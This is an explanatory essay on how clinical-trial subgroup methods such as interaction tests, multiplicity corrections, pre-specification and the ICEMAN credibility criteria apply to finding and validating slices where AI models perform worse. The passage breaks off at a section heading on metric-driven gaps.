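# Finding and validating AI failure slices: what subgroup analysis in clinical trials can and cannot offer

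## Failure slices, trial subgroups and the argument for borrowing

A failure slice is a group of inputs or users that a person can describe and on which a machine learning model does worse than it does elsewhere. A model with excellent average performance can have several failure slices. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example. Models for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays relied on the presence of chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. These models were often wrong on X-rays without a drain, and a missed collapsed lung in an untreated patient can be fatal.

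People don't always think to check the worst slices, so researchers have built tools to search for others. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, studied a model that classifies chest X-rays by whether the heart is enlarged, with an overall accuracy of 87%. When they split the test images by recorded facts such as age, sex and other findings on the X-ray, accuracy in the worst group was 80%. They also had an algorithm sort the images into 15 clusters, and accuracy in the worst cluster was 61%. Some of that drop may come from differences in how common enlarged hearts are between clusters, but measures that don't depend on this also varied widely.

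A tool that searches thousands of candidate slices will find some that look bad purely by chance. Clinical trial statisticians have long had the same problem with patients, because if they split the patients of a failed trial in enough ways, the drug will seem to work in some group. They have developed special tests and corrections for the number of comparisons, and they habitually ask for confirmation on separate data. Borrowing these methods for AI models is an obvious idea, but whether it is a good one depends on how similar the two problems are.

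### Slices and gaps

Here, a model is anything that takes an input (an X-ray, a patient record, a question) and returns an output (a diagnosis, a risk score, an answer). Developers evaluate a model on a labelled test set, which consists of examples they kept out of training, each with its correct answer. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a single output is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average over the test set is the error rate. Other losses take confidence into account. Log loss, which is common for yes/no predictions, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A model that gives 50% every time has a log loss of 0.693, and one that is confidently wrong has a much higher loss.

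A slice is a subset of the inputs or users that a rule picks out, such as "age over 80 and admitted by ambulance". Its complement is every test example outside it, including 85-year-olds who arrived by taxi and 30-year-olds who came by ambulance. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, compares each group only with people who differ from it on every listed attribute, rather than with the whole complement. It compares women under 25 with people who are neither women nor under 25, which leaves out older women and young men.

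The gap is what the two error rates differ by:

gap = error rate inside the slice − error rate in the complement

Average loss can replace the error rate. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) report an unusually large gap in *Measurement Under Selection*. They put 160 questions to the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to find a code in a set of linked tables to answer each one. The model was wrong 65% of the time when getting from a project to its code took three lookups and 7.5% of the time when it took one, a gap of 57.5 percentage points.

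A gap can also be real but too small to matter. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore say that a model fails on a slice only if its performance there is worse than its performance elsewhere by more than some tolerance, which depends on the application. In their experiments, they set it at 10 points of accuracy. Testers have to set the tolerance before testing starts, or they can always choose one that makes their favourite slice count as a failure.

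Any gap that a developer measures on a test set is an estimate of the real gap across all the examples the model might ever receive. Nobody can observe the real gap.

### Arms and subgroups

In a randomised trial, chance decides which treatment each patient gets. The resulting groups are called arms. One arm might take a new drug and the other a placebo. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the companion to a widely used checklist for reporting trials, randomisation tends to balance the arms on traits that affect the outcome, including traits that nobody knows about. It also lets statisticians use probability theory to work out how easily chance alone could have produced the difference in outcomes between the arms. That difference is the estimated treatment effect. If 20% of the placebo patients die and 15% of the drug patients die,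 it is five percentage points.

A subgroup is a subset of the patients in a trial, such as those over 65. Researchers examine subgroups to find out whether the treatment helps some patients more than others. They check this with a test of interaction, which compares the treatment effect in one subgroup with the effect in another. Trial statisticians are wary of subgroup findings. Hopewell and colleagues warn that later studies are especially unlikely to confirm a finding if researchers thought of the subgroup comparison after looking at the data.

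### Measuring luck

Both fields use the same basic methods to tell a real difference from one due to chance. Suppose a model gets 1,000 of 10,000 test examples wrong, an error rate of 10%. A developer suspects that it does worse on one slice of 2,500 examples. The model gets 278 of those wrong (11.1%) and 722 of the other 7,500 wrong (9.6%), a measured gap of 1.5 percentage points.

The null hypothesis is the claim that the developer puts to the test, here that the real gap is zero. The standard error describes how much the measured gap would typically vary from one test set to another of the same size. With an error rate p, n examples in the slice and m in the complement, it comes to roughly

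standard error ≈ √( p(1 − p) × (1/n + 1/m) )

For the suspected slice this gives a standard error of 0.69 points, so the measured gap is a little over two standard errors above zero. The p-value, calculated from that distance, is the chance of getting a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the calculation, were true. Here it is about 1.5%.

People constantly misread p-values. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list 25 misinterpretations, the first being that the p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It can't be, because the calculation assumes that hypothesis is true. They also point to an assumption most users forget, that nobody chose to present the p-value because it was small. A developer who tests a single suspected slice meets this assumption, but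 a tool that tests every slice and shows its user the smallest p-values violates it.

By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. At this 5% level, about one in 20 tests of true null hypotheses gives a significant result, which is a false positive. A test can also miss a real gap. Power is the probability of detecting a real gap of a given size, and it depends heavily on the number of examples in the slice. In the slice of 2,500, a test at the 5% level will almost certainly detect a real gap of five points. In a slice of 100, the standard error is about three points, and the same test detects a five-point gap only about half the time.

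### Eight hundred slices

Now suppose the developer has the same model and 10,000 examples but no suspected slice. The developer has recorded 20 yes/no attributes for each example (over 80 or not, admitted by ambulance or not, and so on) and has a tool test every slice defined by one or two attributes. Each attribute gives two slices, one for yes and one for no, which makes 40. There are 190 pairs of attributes, and each pair gives four slices, which adds 760 for a total of 800.

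Suppose the model has no failure slices, so every real gap is zero. Each of the 800 tests still has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the developer gets a list of about 40 false failure slices.

Overlap between slices doesn't change the average number of false positives. But because overlapping slices share examples, their false positives tend to occur together, so one test set may produce far more than 40 and another far fewer. A test for differences in either direction flags about 40 slices, as does a test for higher error alone, but in roughly half of them the model seems to do better.

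False positives become a problem with far fewer than 800 slices. In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, the paper on the search tool Slice Finder, Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) calculate that eight tests at the 5% level carry a 34% chance of at least one false positive, assuming the tests are independent. The more realistic case, where some failures are real, is in a way more awkward. If five of the 800 slices have real gaps large enough for the test to detect, the developer's list has about 45 entries, with nothing to distinguish those five from the false positives.

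Real searches are often larger. Allowing three attributes per slice would add 9,120 candidates to the example. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 features of the patients and their admissions. There were 34,716 slices defined by at most two features, and an uncorrected test at the 5% level would flag about 1,700 of them by chance alone. Slice Finder flagged 748. It is hard to say how many of those are real, since hospital records don't show which slices are true failures.

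Developers, auditors, regulators and hospitals all have a stake in telling real failure slices from chance patterns. A developer may collect new training data for a slice that never needed it and miss the real failure further down the list. Auditors may publish their findings, and the pattern that looks strongest may owe the most to chance. Regulators have a growing number of products to judge. Bissoto and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,247 AI-assisted medical devices by May 2025, and they cite a review in which fewer than 19% of approved devices came with information on age subgroups and fewer than 4% with information on race or ethnicity. The FDA's draft guidance on such devices refers to subgroup analysis as a check for bias, according to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*.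 An estimated 65% of US hospitals were using prediction models in 2023, according to a figure cited in Neher and Wolfson's *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), and a model's record elsewhere may not hold for a given hospital's patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues mention the widely discussed Epic Sepsis Model, which did worse on patient populations with more sepsis, cancer and other illnesses.

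### Five premises

Some researchers have started borrowing already. Neher and Wolfson, who are biostatisticians, built a slice search whose every step has to pass a test that they adjust for the number of attributes it considers. Repantis and colleagues select error patterns on one part of their data and check them on another. The general argument for doing this sort of thing has five premises:

1. A gap is the same kind of quantity as a difference in treatment effect between subgroups.
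2. Someone can list the candidate slices, and so a statistician can compute the rate of false reports.
3. Where a search chooses the candidates, a statistician can reproduce the luck of its winner.
4. A second sample can test the same slice that the first sample proposed.
5. False reports and missed failures cost roughly what they cost in trials.

If all five are true, a slice that has passed the trial statisticians' checks deserves about as much trust as a patient subgroup that has passed them.

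The tests transfer because the gap between a slice and its complement is like a difference in treatment effect between two groups of patients. An analyst could take the test that trialists use to compare older with younger patients, apply it to the slice and its complement, and read the result in the same way.

Listing the candidates matters because every correction for multiple tests has to be applied to a defined set of tests. The candidate family is the full set of slices that the developer could have reported, including any that somebody examined and dropped without mention. In the example, knowing that the family has 800 members lets the developer work out that a 5% cut-off should produce 40 false positives, and choose a stricter one.

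A search that picks its own slices may not leave such a list, but an analyst can still check its best find against chance. Among 800 independent tests with no real gap anywhere, the largest measured gap will typically be about 3.2 standard errors above zero. For a slice of 2,500 examples, that is 2.2 points, with a p-value of about 0.0007, which would look overwhelming to anyone who saw it alone. To see what chance can produce, the analyst can shuffle the model's errors at random across the examples, so that no slice has a real gap, and run the whole search again. After many such runs, the analyst can compare the actual best find with the best finds from the shuffled data.

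To confirm slices on a second sample, analysts split the labelled examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. They propose or select slices on the discovery set, then check them on the holdout set, which played no part in the choice. If a gap in the discovery set is due to chance, there is no reason to expect it in the holdout set. The slicing rule, the function that decides whether an example belongs to the slice, has to pick out the same kind of example in both sets. "Age over 80 and admitted by ambulance" does so easily.

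The argument for borrowing trial methods also assumes that their usual error rates suit failure slices. Trial designers commonly accept a 5% risk of declaring an effect where there is none, and they recruit enough patients for a power of 80% or 90%, as in several of the published sample-size calculations that Hopewell and colleagues reprint. With that power, a trial misses a real effect of the target size 20% or 10% of the time. An analyst who uses these settings for slices accepts the same balance between chasing a failure that isn't there and leaving a real one in the model.

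## How drug trials test whether a subgroup differs

How strongly a small p-value in a subgroup supports a claim depends on what the investigators committed to before they saw any results. In a confirmatory analysis, they state the claim and the test it has to pass in advance, then run that test. In an exploratory analysis, they search the results for patterns they hadn't specified in advance. Exploring is legitimate, but it produces hypotheses rather than conclusions. Desai, Pieper and Mahaffey (2014), in *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses*, point out that testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it is circular.

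### Commitments before the data

Investigators pre-specify a subgroup analysis by writing it into the trial's protocol before they see the results. A complete pre-specification fixes the subgroups, the direction of the expected difference, the test and the error limit.

Subgroups need exact boundaries, because investigators who are free to move an age limit can often find one that makes older and younger patients look different. *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, by Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), describes a trial of the breast cancer drug everolimus in which investigators divided patients by a score for chromosomal instability. They set the cutoff at the 75th percentile because a search showed that this cutoff gave the largest difference in benefit.

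When investigators predict the direction of a subgroup difference, the results can prove them wrong. In a trial comparing vasopressin with norepinephrine for septic shock, the investigators predicted that vasopressin would have a bigger advantage in sicker patients, but it seemed to do better in less sick ones. If they had only planned to "look at severity", they could have presented this as a discovery.

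Researchers fix the test by naming the outcome, the time of measurement and the statistical model. Otherwise, researchers who find no greater benefit for women in deaths at one year may still find one in hospital admissions at two years.

The error limit is the accepted risk of a false positive, typically 5%. If the investigators want to make several claims, they must decide in advance how to divide this limit among them. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (Xi, Huang and Wang, 2026) suggests giving set portions of it to different kinds of test. *Consistency‐Based Approach to Adjust for Multiplicity in Confirmatory Subgroup Analysis* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a common alternative for drugs aimed at patients with a particular biological marker. The investigators first test the drug in patients who have the marker, then test it in the whole trial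 population only if it succeeds. Because the second test depends on success in the first, both can use the full 5%.

Not every trial with several subgroups needs such an arrangement. Stallard, Todd and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the need to adjust for multiplicity in confirmatory clinical trials* that investigators should correct for multiple tests when one drug has several chances to succeed across subgroups, but not when each subgroup gets a different drug. By that reasoning, a slice search needs correcting because it tests one model for failure hundreds of times.

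A long list of planned subgroups also carries little weight. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the investigation of subgroups in confirmatory clinical trials* (2019) does not treat merely listing a factor as a sign of particular interest in it.

### The interaction test

Suppose investigators randomise 2,000 men and 1,000 women, half of each to a drug and half to a placebo, and count the deaths.

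| | Deaths on placebo | Deaths on drug | Effect (percentage points) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | −4 | 1.72 | 0.02 |
| Women | 75 of 500 (15%) | 60 of 500 (12%) | −3 | 2.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is significant in men but not in women, even though the estimated effect in women is nearly as large. The p-value for women is higher mainly because the trial has half as many women as men, which makes the estimate less precise. The difference in significance therefore doesn't show that the drug works only in men. Desai and colleagues report that investigators often compare subgroups by their p-values.

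The correct approach is to test the difference between the two effects, which is one percentage point. Since the men and the women are separate patients, its standard error is √(1.72² + 2.16²), or 2.76 points. The observed difference is about a third of a standard error, and the p-value is 0.72. The trial provides no evidence that the drug works differently in men and women. (It doesn't prove that the effects are equal either, because with a standard error that large the test could easily miss a real difference of several points.)

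Statisticians usually run this test as a regression. Henderson, Louis and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian analysis of heterogeneous treatment effects for patient-centered outcomes research*, give a general formula, which for two subgroups comes to

expected outcome = β₀ + β₁X + γ₀T + γ₁TX

T is 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for those on placebo, and X is 1 for women and 0 for men. In the example, β₀ is the 20% risk of death for men on placebo. β₁ is −5 points, the risk for women on placebo minus the risk for men on placebo. γ₀ is −4 points, the drug's effect in men, and γ₁ is +1 point, the drug's effect in women minus its effect in men. The null hypothesis is that γ₁ = 0. A trait with more than two levels, such as the patient's region, has several terms like γ₁, and the null hypothesis is that they are all zero.

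The formula separates prognostic factors from effect modifiers, which are easy to confuse. A prognostic factor is a trait that predicts the outcome whichever treatment a patient gets. Sex is a prognostic factor in this example because women die less often than men on both the drug and the placebo. An effect modifier is a trait that changes how much the treatment helps. Sex would be an effect modifier only if the true γ₁ were not zero.

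Whether the interaction is zero can depend on the scale. The drug cuts the risk of death from 20% to 16% in men and from 15% to 12% in women. The absolute effects differ slightly, at four deaths prevented per hundred men and three per hundred women, but the risk falls by a fifth in both groups, so there is no interaction on the relative scale. The European Medicines Agency recommends starting with the usual scale for the outcome and adding the other where subgroups seem to differ. Patients have reason to care about the absolute scale, because a small absolute benefit may not outweigh the side effects.

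Even a significant interaction can be weak evidence. In *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials*, Fingerhut, Uranues and colleagues (2024) revisited their own trial of Hemopatch, a patch that surgeons place on the cut end of the pancreas to prevent leaks. Over the whole trial, the patch made no significant difference (p = 0.120). Among the 135 patients whose surgeons sewed the pancreas shut by hand, 26% had leaks without the patch and 10% with it. Among the 180 patients whose surgeons used staples, 21% had leaks with or without the patch. The interaction between the patch and the closure method was significant (p = 0.034).

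However, Fingerhut and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the results. They used a significance cut-off of 0.025 to allow for two subgroup comparisons, and the interaction's p-value was above it. The cut-off also didn't account for the more than ten other characteristics of the patients and operations that they had examined before settling on those two comparisons. They call for a new trial limited to hand-sewn patients. Such a trial could show that the patch works in these patients, but not that it works better in them than in others.

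An interaction test also can't identify which trait causes the difference between subgroups. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a drug whose effect depends on body weight. Since men and women differ in weight on average, the drug will seem to work differently in the two sexes, even if sex makes no difference among people of the same weight.

### Subgroups that form after randomisation

The interaction test relies on a fair comparison inside each subgroup. Randomisation provides this when subgroup membership is settled before treatments are assigned, so the men on the drug resemble the men on placebo. The comparison is no longer protected by randomisation if the treatment affects who ends up in the subgroup.

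Schandelmaier and colleagues illustrate the problem with a trial of intensive insulin treatment in intensive care. Among patients who stayed less than three days, more died with intensive insulin than with ordinary care, so the treatment seemed to harm them. But intensive insulin also shortened stays, so some fairly sick patients left within three days, whereas with ordinary care only healthier patients did. The short-stay analysis therefore compared sicker patients on intensive insulin with healthier patients on ordinary care, and this alone could account for the extra deaths.

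A more common version is the "per-protocol" analysis, which includes only patients who stuck to their assigned treatment. Desai and colleagues imagine a harmful drug that makes some patients stop taking it. The analysis leaves out many of the people the drug was hurting, so the drug looks safer than it is.

Trialists therefore generally define subgroups by traits measured before randomisation. Schandelmaier and colleagues make an exception for traits that treatment can't change, such as age and sex, even if they are recorded late. *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines?* sets three conditions that a subgroup finding must meet before it can enter a clinical guideline, and one is that the trait was measured before randomisation. The Hemopatch comparison meets that condition because the surgeons had closed the pancreas before they learned whether the patient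 would get a patch.

Someone comparing two versions of an AI model could make the same mistake with a slice like "X-rays that the model called normal". Each version would pick out a different set of X-rays, and one set might be harder than the other.

### Regulators and credibility criteria

Regulators often look at subgroups after a trial has succeeded overall, to check that the benefit extends to everyone who would get the drug. Interaction tests often miss differences that matter to patients, so for this exploratory work the European Medicines Agency wants p-value cut-offs looser than 5% and recommends against correcting for the number of subgroups. It treats a significant result only as a reason to investigate. Before believing the result, its assessors look for a biological reason to expect the difference and for the same difference in other trials.

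The agency also doesn't let companies dismiss a bad result in a subgroup just because nobody planned to look there. It considers missing a real difference as serious as finding a false one. This suits slice searches well, because the people running them are also looking for harm.

A company that wants to use a subgroup to get its drug approved faces much stricter requirements. If the trial succeeded but the overall benefit is unconvincing, the company normally has to show that the subgroup is a recognised clinical category, that there is a pharmacological reason for the difference, and that other trials found it too. The statistical evidence within the subgroup has to be as strong as the agency would expect for a whole trial population. If the trial failed, the company cannot make a confirmatory claim about any subgroup and should usually run another trial.

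The FDA also wants evidence of "consistency across key patient subsets", a phrase that Henderson and colleagues quote from its guidance. Deng and colleagues describe the agency's 2019 guidance on enrichment, which means recruiting more of the patients who seem most likely to benefit. The FDA encourages companies to also include some patients without the relevant marker, unless there is already good reason to think the drug won't help them. A trial that leaves them out can't show whether the marker makes a difference. That difference can be large. The cancer drug gefitinib failed in its full trial population, but investigators later showed a strong benefit in patients with certain mutations.

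ICEMAN, the instrument that Schandelmaier and colleagues developed, turns the methodologists' advice into a checklist. For a single trial it has five core questions, each with four possible answers. These are the extremes:

| Question | Least credible answer | Most credible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the investigators predict the direction? | They thought of it afterwards or predicted the opposite | They predicted it correctly in a protocol |
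| Does earlier evidence support the difference? | Earlier evidence suggests the opposite direction | Strong, such as a significant interaction in a related trial |
| What is the interaction p-value? | Above 0.05 | 0.005 or less |
| How many effect modifiers did they test? | More than 10, without a correction | 3 or fewer under a protocol, or any number with a correction |
| Where did they divide a continuous trait, such as age? | Wherever the data gave the best result | Nowhere: they used the full range of values |

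A low p-value can't make up for bad answers to the checklist's other questions. Schandelmaier and colleagues apply the checklist to a trial of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in injured patients. Treatment within an hour of injury cut deaths from bleeding by about a third, while treatment after three hours seemed to increase them. The interaction p-value was below 0.0001, yet they rate the finding as only moderately credible. They found no earlier trial or cohort study showing a similar difference.

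By the same rules, a finding that gets the worst answer on two questions usually has low credibility at most, meaning a 25–50% chance that the difference is real. A tool that tests 20 attributes without prior predictions or correction for multiple testing gets the worst answer on two questions, whatever its results.

Those percentages are rough guesses, though. In *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (2020), the same group acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary and that their experts initially disagreed about them. They caution that the core questions may not cover everything that matters when an algorithm searches for the subgroups. They would like to check the ratings against attempts to replicate subgroup findings, but doubt there will ever be enough.

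### How subgroup findings have held up

In the ISIS-2 trial, published in 1988, investigators gave aspirin or a placebo to 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. Over the next five weeks, 9.4% of the aspirin group died of vascular causes, against 11.8% of the placebo group. To show how misleading subgroups can be, the investigators also divided the patients by star sign. This produced a famous false finding, that aspirin didn't help patients born under Gemini or Libra. In that subgroup, 11.1% died on aspirin and 10.2% on placebo, compared with 9.0% and 12.1% among everyone else.

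An interaction test wouldn't have helped here, although people usually tell this story as a warning against looking at subgroups separately. The two effects differ by about four percentage points, roughly three times the standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.002, low enough for ICEMAN's best answer on the p-value question. But there are 66 ways to choose two star signs out of twelve, so even if aspirin worked equally well for everyone, a trial would have roughly a one in ten chance of containing a pair that differed this much.

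According to Schandelmaier and colleagues, the first large trial of aspirin in patients who had had a transient ischaemic attack, or "mini-stroke", suggested that it prevented strokes in men but not in women. Many doctors withheld aspirin from women for years, until later studies failed to find the difference. Schandelmaier and colleagues also describe a trial of surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck. Its investigators tested more than 20 traits and concluded that patients on low-dose aspirin benefited less from the surgery. When a later trial randomised patients having this surgery to low or high doses of aspirin, the low-dose group did better.

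The heart failure trial PRAISE, which Milton Packer and colleagues published in 1996, had a much more credible subgroup result. They gave amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, or a placebo to 1,153 patients with severe heart failure, and randomised patients with and without coronary artery disease separately. Amlodipine made no significant difference overall. But among the 421 patients without coronary disease, it lowered the risk of death by 46% (p < 0.001), and the others saw no benefit.

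They then ran a second trial, as regulators would want. PRAISE-2 enrolled 1,654 patients without coronary disease, and this time the death rate was about 9% higher with amlodipine, a difference that chance could easily explain. Planning the subgroup in advance and getting a very small p-value hadn't been enough to make the original result reliable. PRAISE-2 could settle the question because it had about four times as many of these patients as the original subgroup.

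Famous cases may give too gloomy a picture, since people retell them because the findings collapsed. In *Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims*, Wallach, Sullivan and Trepanowski (2017) systematically collected 117 subgroup claims from the abstracts of randomised trials. Only 46 of the claims were supported by a significant interaction test. Other researchers had tried to confirm just five of those 46, and none of their attempts produced a significant interaction.

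Five retests are too few to estimate how many subgroup claims are false. Even if a third of the claims were true and every retest of a true claim succeeded, all five retests would fail about 13% of the time. Retests can also miss real differences. The other 41 claims are more worrying because nobody had checked them.

Trialists also tend to ignore the number of subgroups they test. *Approaches to multiplicity in publicly funded pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Pike, Reeves and Rogers, 2022) reviewed 138 pragmatic trials, which test treatments under everyday conditions, published in seven leading medical journals and report series in the first half of 2018. None were part of an application to sell a drug, for which companies must follow regulators' guidance on multiple tests. Investigators analysed subgroups in 85 of the trials, with a median of four analyses per trial, and in 77 of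 those 85 they made no allowance for multiple tests. Four independent tests at the 5% level carry a 19% chance of at least one false positive.

These investigators could cite the European Medicines Agency's advice against correcting exploratory analyses. But that advice depends on somebody following up the suspicious results, and Wallach and colleagues found that this rarely happens. Pike and colleagues also surveyed statisticians at 27 British clinical trials units. Only six would consider correcting for multiple subgroup analyses, and 21 said that having more subgroups wouldn't make them more likely to correct.

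## Is a performance gap like a difference in treatment effect?

Trialists comparing older and younger patients first estimate the drug's effect in each group, which requires a placebo arm. A developer measuring a performance gap has only one model's error rates on two sets of examples, with no comparison arm. The first premise, that a gap is the same kind of quantity as a difference in treatment effect, therefore fails for a single model, although developers can often add a comparison arm.

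### One arm or two

Consider an invented trial that records each patient's age and whether they carry a certain genetic marker.

| Patients | Died on placebo | Died on drug | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 30% | 24% | −6 |
| 65 or under | 15% | 9% | −6 |
| With the marker | 20% | 10% | −10 |
| Without the marker | 20% | 18% | −2 |

Age is a prognostic factor because older patients die more often in both arms, but the drug saves six in every hundred patients whatever their age. The marker is an effect modifier because the drug helps carriers five times as much as non-carriers, though the marker makes no difference on placebo.

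Without the placebo column, we would see a difference of 15 points by age and only eight by marker. Anyone who had just the drug arm would think that age mattered more, and couldn't tell that the drug works equally well in both age groups.

A patient trait can be prognostic, an effect modifier, or both. Henderson and colleagues reanalysed SOLVD, a trial of the heart failure drug enalapril. On placebo, patients over 65 died or went into hospital at a rate about 29% higher than otherwise similar younger patients (p = 0.001), but there was no significant interaction between age and treatment (p = 0.296). Ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, was both prognostic and an effect modifier. The third of patients with the highest values did much better on placebo than the third with the lowest, and also gained less from the drug (p = 0.009).

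Serra, Geronimi and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Novel Approach to Assess the Predictiveness of a Continuous Biomarker* that researchers can't separate the two roles without a control arm. This problem is common in cancer research. If patients with some marker respond well to a new drug, that doesn't show that the marker identifies who should get it. *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma* reports that patients with a better outlook also respond better to ordinary chemotherapy.

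A performance gap is like a difference in outcomes between two subgroups of patients who all took the drug. Suppose a model misreads 24% of X-rays from portable machines and 9% of the rest. Portable machines may take blurrier pictures, in which case any model would do worse on them.

The labels may also be worse in the slice. Suppose a model gives the wrong yes/no diagnosis to 5% of patients both inside and outside the slice, but the recorded diagnoses are wrong for 10% of patients inside it and 2% outside. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the measured error rates will be 14% and 6.8%. The developer will find a gap of about seven points that comes entirely from the labels.

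Even perfect labels and unlimited data wouldn't make gaps disappear. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) consider the best possible model, which gives each person the exact probability of the outcome given the available information. They go through six ways groups can differ, and the best possible model doesn't guarantee equal performance across groups in any of them. For example, if everyone in a slice has a 30% risk of returning to hospital and everyone else has a 10% risk, the best yes/no prediction is always "no". It is wrong 30% of the time in the slice and 10% elsewhere, and nobody could reduce this 20-point gap without new information.

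### Supplying the second arm

The simplest comparator is another model that classifies the same examples. Suppose a hospital is thinking of replacing model A with model B.

| Patients | Error rate of A | Error rate of B | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 and admitted by ambulance | 20% | 22% | +2 |
| Everyone else | 10% | 6% | −4 |

This table has the same form as a trial, and the interaction is

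interaction = (loss of B − loss of A in the slice) − (loss of B − loss of A in the complement)

which is 2 − (−4), or six points. It also equals B's gap of 16 points minus A's gap of 10. Anything that adds the same amount to both models' error rates in the slice drops out. A slice search can look for interactions with hardly any modification. Chung and colleagues note that a tool can treat the two models as one whose loss on each example is the second model's loss minus the first's.

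The hospital should probably care more about the +2 than about the interaction, because B could improve less in the slice than elsewhere and still be the better model for those patients. Here B is worse for them, but the overall error rate would hide this. If the slice contains a tenth of patients, B cuts the overall error rate from 11% to 7.6%. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing changes to software built on language models, describes a stricter standard, under which a new version fails if it falls below a threshold, such as the old version's performance, on even one slice.

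Comparing two models has a big advantage over the usual parallel-group trial, in which each patient gets only one treatment. Every example can go through both models, so the two arms consist of the same examples and randomisation is unnecessary.

Pairing also makes the estimates more precise. Suppose the slice has 1,000 examples, with 60 that only B gets wrong and 40 that only A gets wrong. The standard error of the two-point change is then about one point. If each model had classified a separate set of 1,000 examples, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, and the hospital would need more than three times as many examples to match the paired comparison's precision. The extra precision helps because interactions are hard to detect. Serra and colleagues mention that a trial may need up to 16 times as many patients to detect an interaction as to detect the drug's overall effect.

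*Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (Chouldechova and G'Sell, 2017) presents a method for finding subgroups in which two classifiers differ. The paper is mainly about fairness, so it compares the models on a disparity, such as how much more often a model wrongly labels people of one race as high-risk than people of another. It calculates this disparity for each model and subtracts one from the other. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) describes the method as recursive partitioning, which builds a tree of subgroups. The method starts with everyone and tests, for each trait, whether the difference between the models changes with that trait. It then splits people by the trait with the strongest evidence of a change and repeats the process in each branch.

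Both models classify the same people, so the makeup of a subgroup can't by itself explain a difference between the models' performance within it. But the comparison can't show whether one model does unusually badly there or the other does unusually well.

Comparing models is also useful where it is unclear what counts as an error. This is partly why *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares pairs of language models instead of grading one. It searches about 80 million words of text for groups of words in similar contexts to which one model gives a much higher probability than the other. Two of the models, the smaller versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, predict text almost equally well on average, so any group of words on which one is clearly better is also a candidate interaction. When the comparison is between a large model and a small one, the large model is better on average, so its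 lead on a group of words suggests an interaction only if it is larger than its average lead.

Two models can share a weakness if developers trained both on data with few ambulance patients. Both may then do badly on those patients, and the interaction will be close to zero even though more data would fix the problem. Human performance can reveal such a weakness. If radiologists read the portable X-rays as accurately as any others, the images aren't too blurry to interpret. But the labels have to come from another source, such as a later scan, because radiologists scored against their own readings would always appear correct.

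The radiologists also have to read the same X-rays as the model. A subgroup search will run on almost any comparison of two groups, fair or not. *A novel application of a data mining technique to study intersections* (McIsaac, Reaume and colleagues, 2021) used a search method that statisticians had developed for drug trials, with gender in place of treatment. Among 21,221 young Canadians, boys scored 3.7 points higher than girls on a 32-point scale of psychosomatic health. The search found a difference of about five points among less affluent students in the upper grades. Gender was not randomised, so the difference isn't a treatment effect, and McIsaac and colleagues present their findings as leads for further research. Comparing a model with radiologists would need the same caution if they just happened to read different X-rays.

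Developers can also try to estimate how much of the error is unavoidable. Pfohl and colleagues propose weighting the whole test set so that its mix of inputs, such as ages and diagnoses, matches the slice's. If the model's weighted error rate matches its error rate in the slice, the mix of inputs accounts for the gap. They tried this on US census survey data with groups defined by race and ethnicity. The mix of inputs accounted for much of the difference between groups when models predicted whether people earned over $50,000, but generally not when they predicted whether people had public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the inputs improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group, so some of the original error must have been avoidable.

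However, an explained gap can still reflect a flaw in the model. If a model performs badly on all 80-year-olds because it had too little training data on them, weighting the test set towards 80-year-olds will reproduce its high error rate in a slice full of them. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a slice where the model lacked training data from one that is hard for every model.

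Neher and Wolfson avoid part of the difficulty by measuring miscalibration, the difference between the risks a model predicts and how often the outcome occurs. If a model gives a group of patients in the slice a 20% risk and 30% of them fall ill, a model that took the slice into account could do better, however hard the outcome is to predict there. But a model can be well calibrated just by giving everyone in the slice the average risk. Neher and Wolfson also warn that treatment can distort the measure. If a model correctly gives patients a 30% risk and doctors respond with a treatment that halves it, only 15% fall ill and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

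Debelak separates predictions that are consistently too high or too low from predictions that are more scattered. For example, an essay-scoring model might mark down all non-native speakers, or it might mark some accurately and others arbitrarily. Debelak takes greater scatter to mean that the model has learned less about the group. That doesn't follow without a comparator, because human markers might also disagree more about those essays.

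### Gaps that come from the metric

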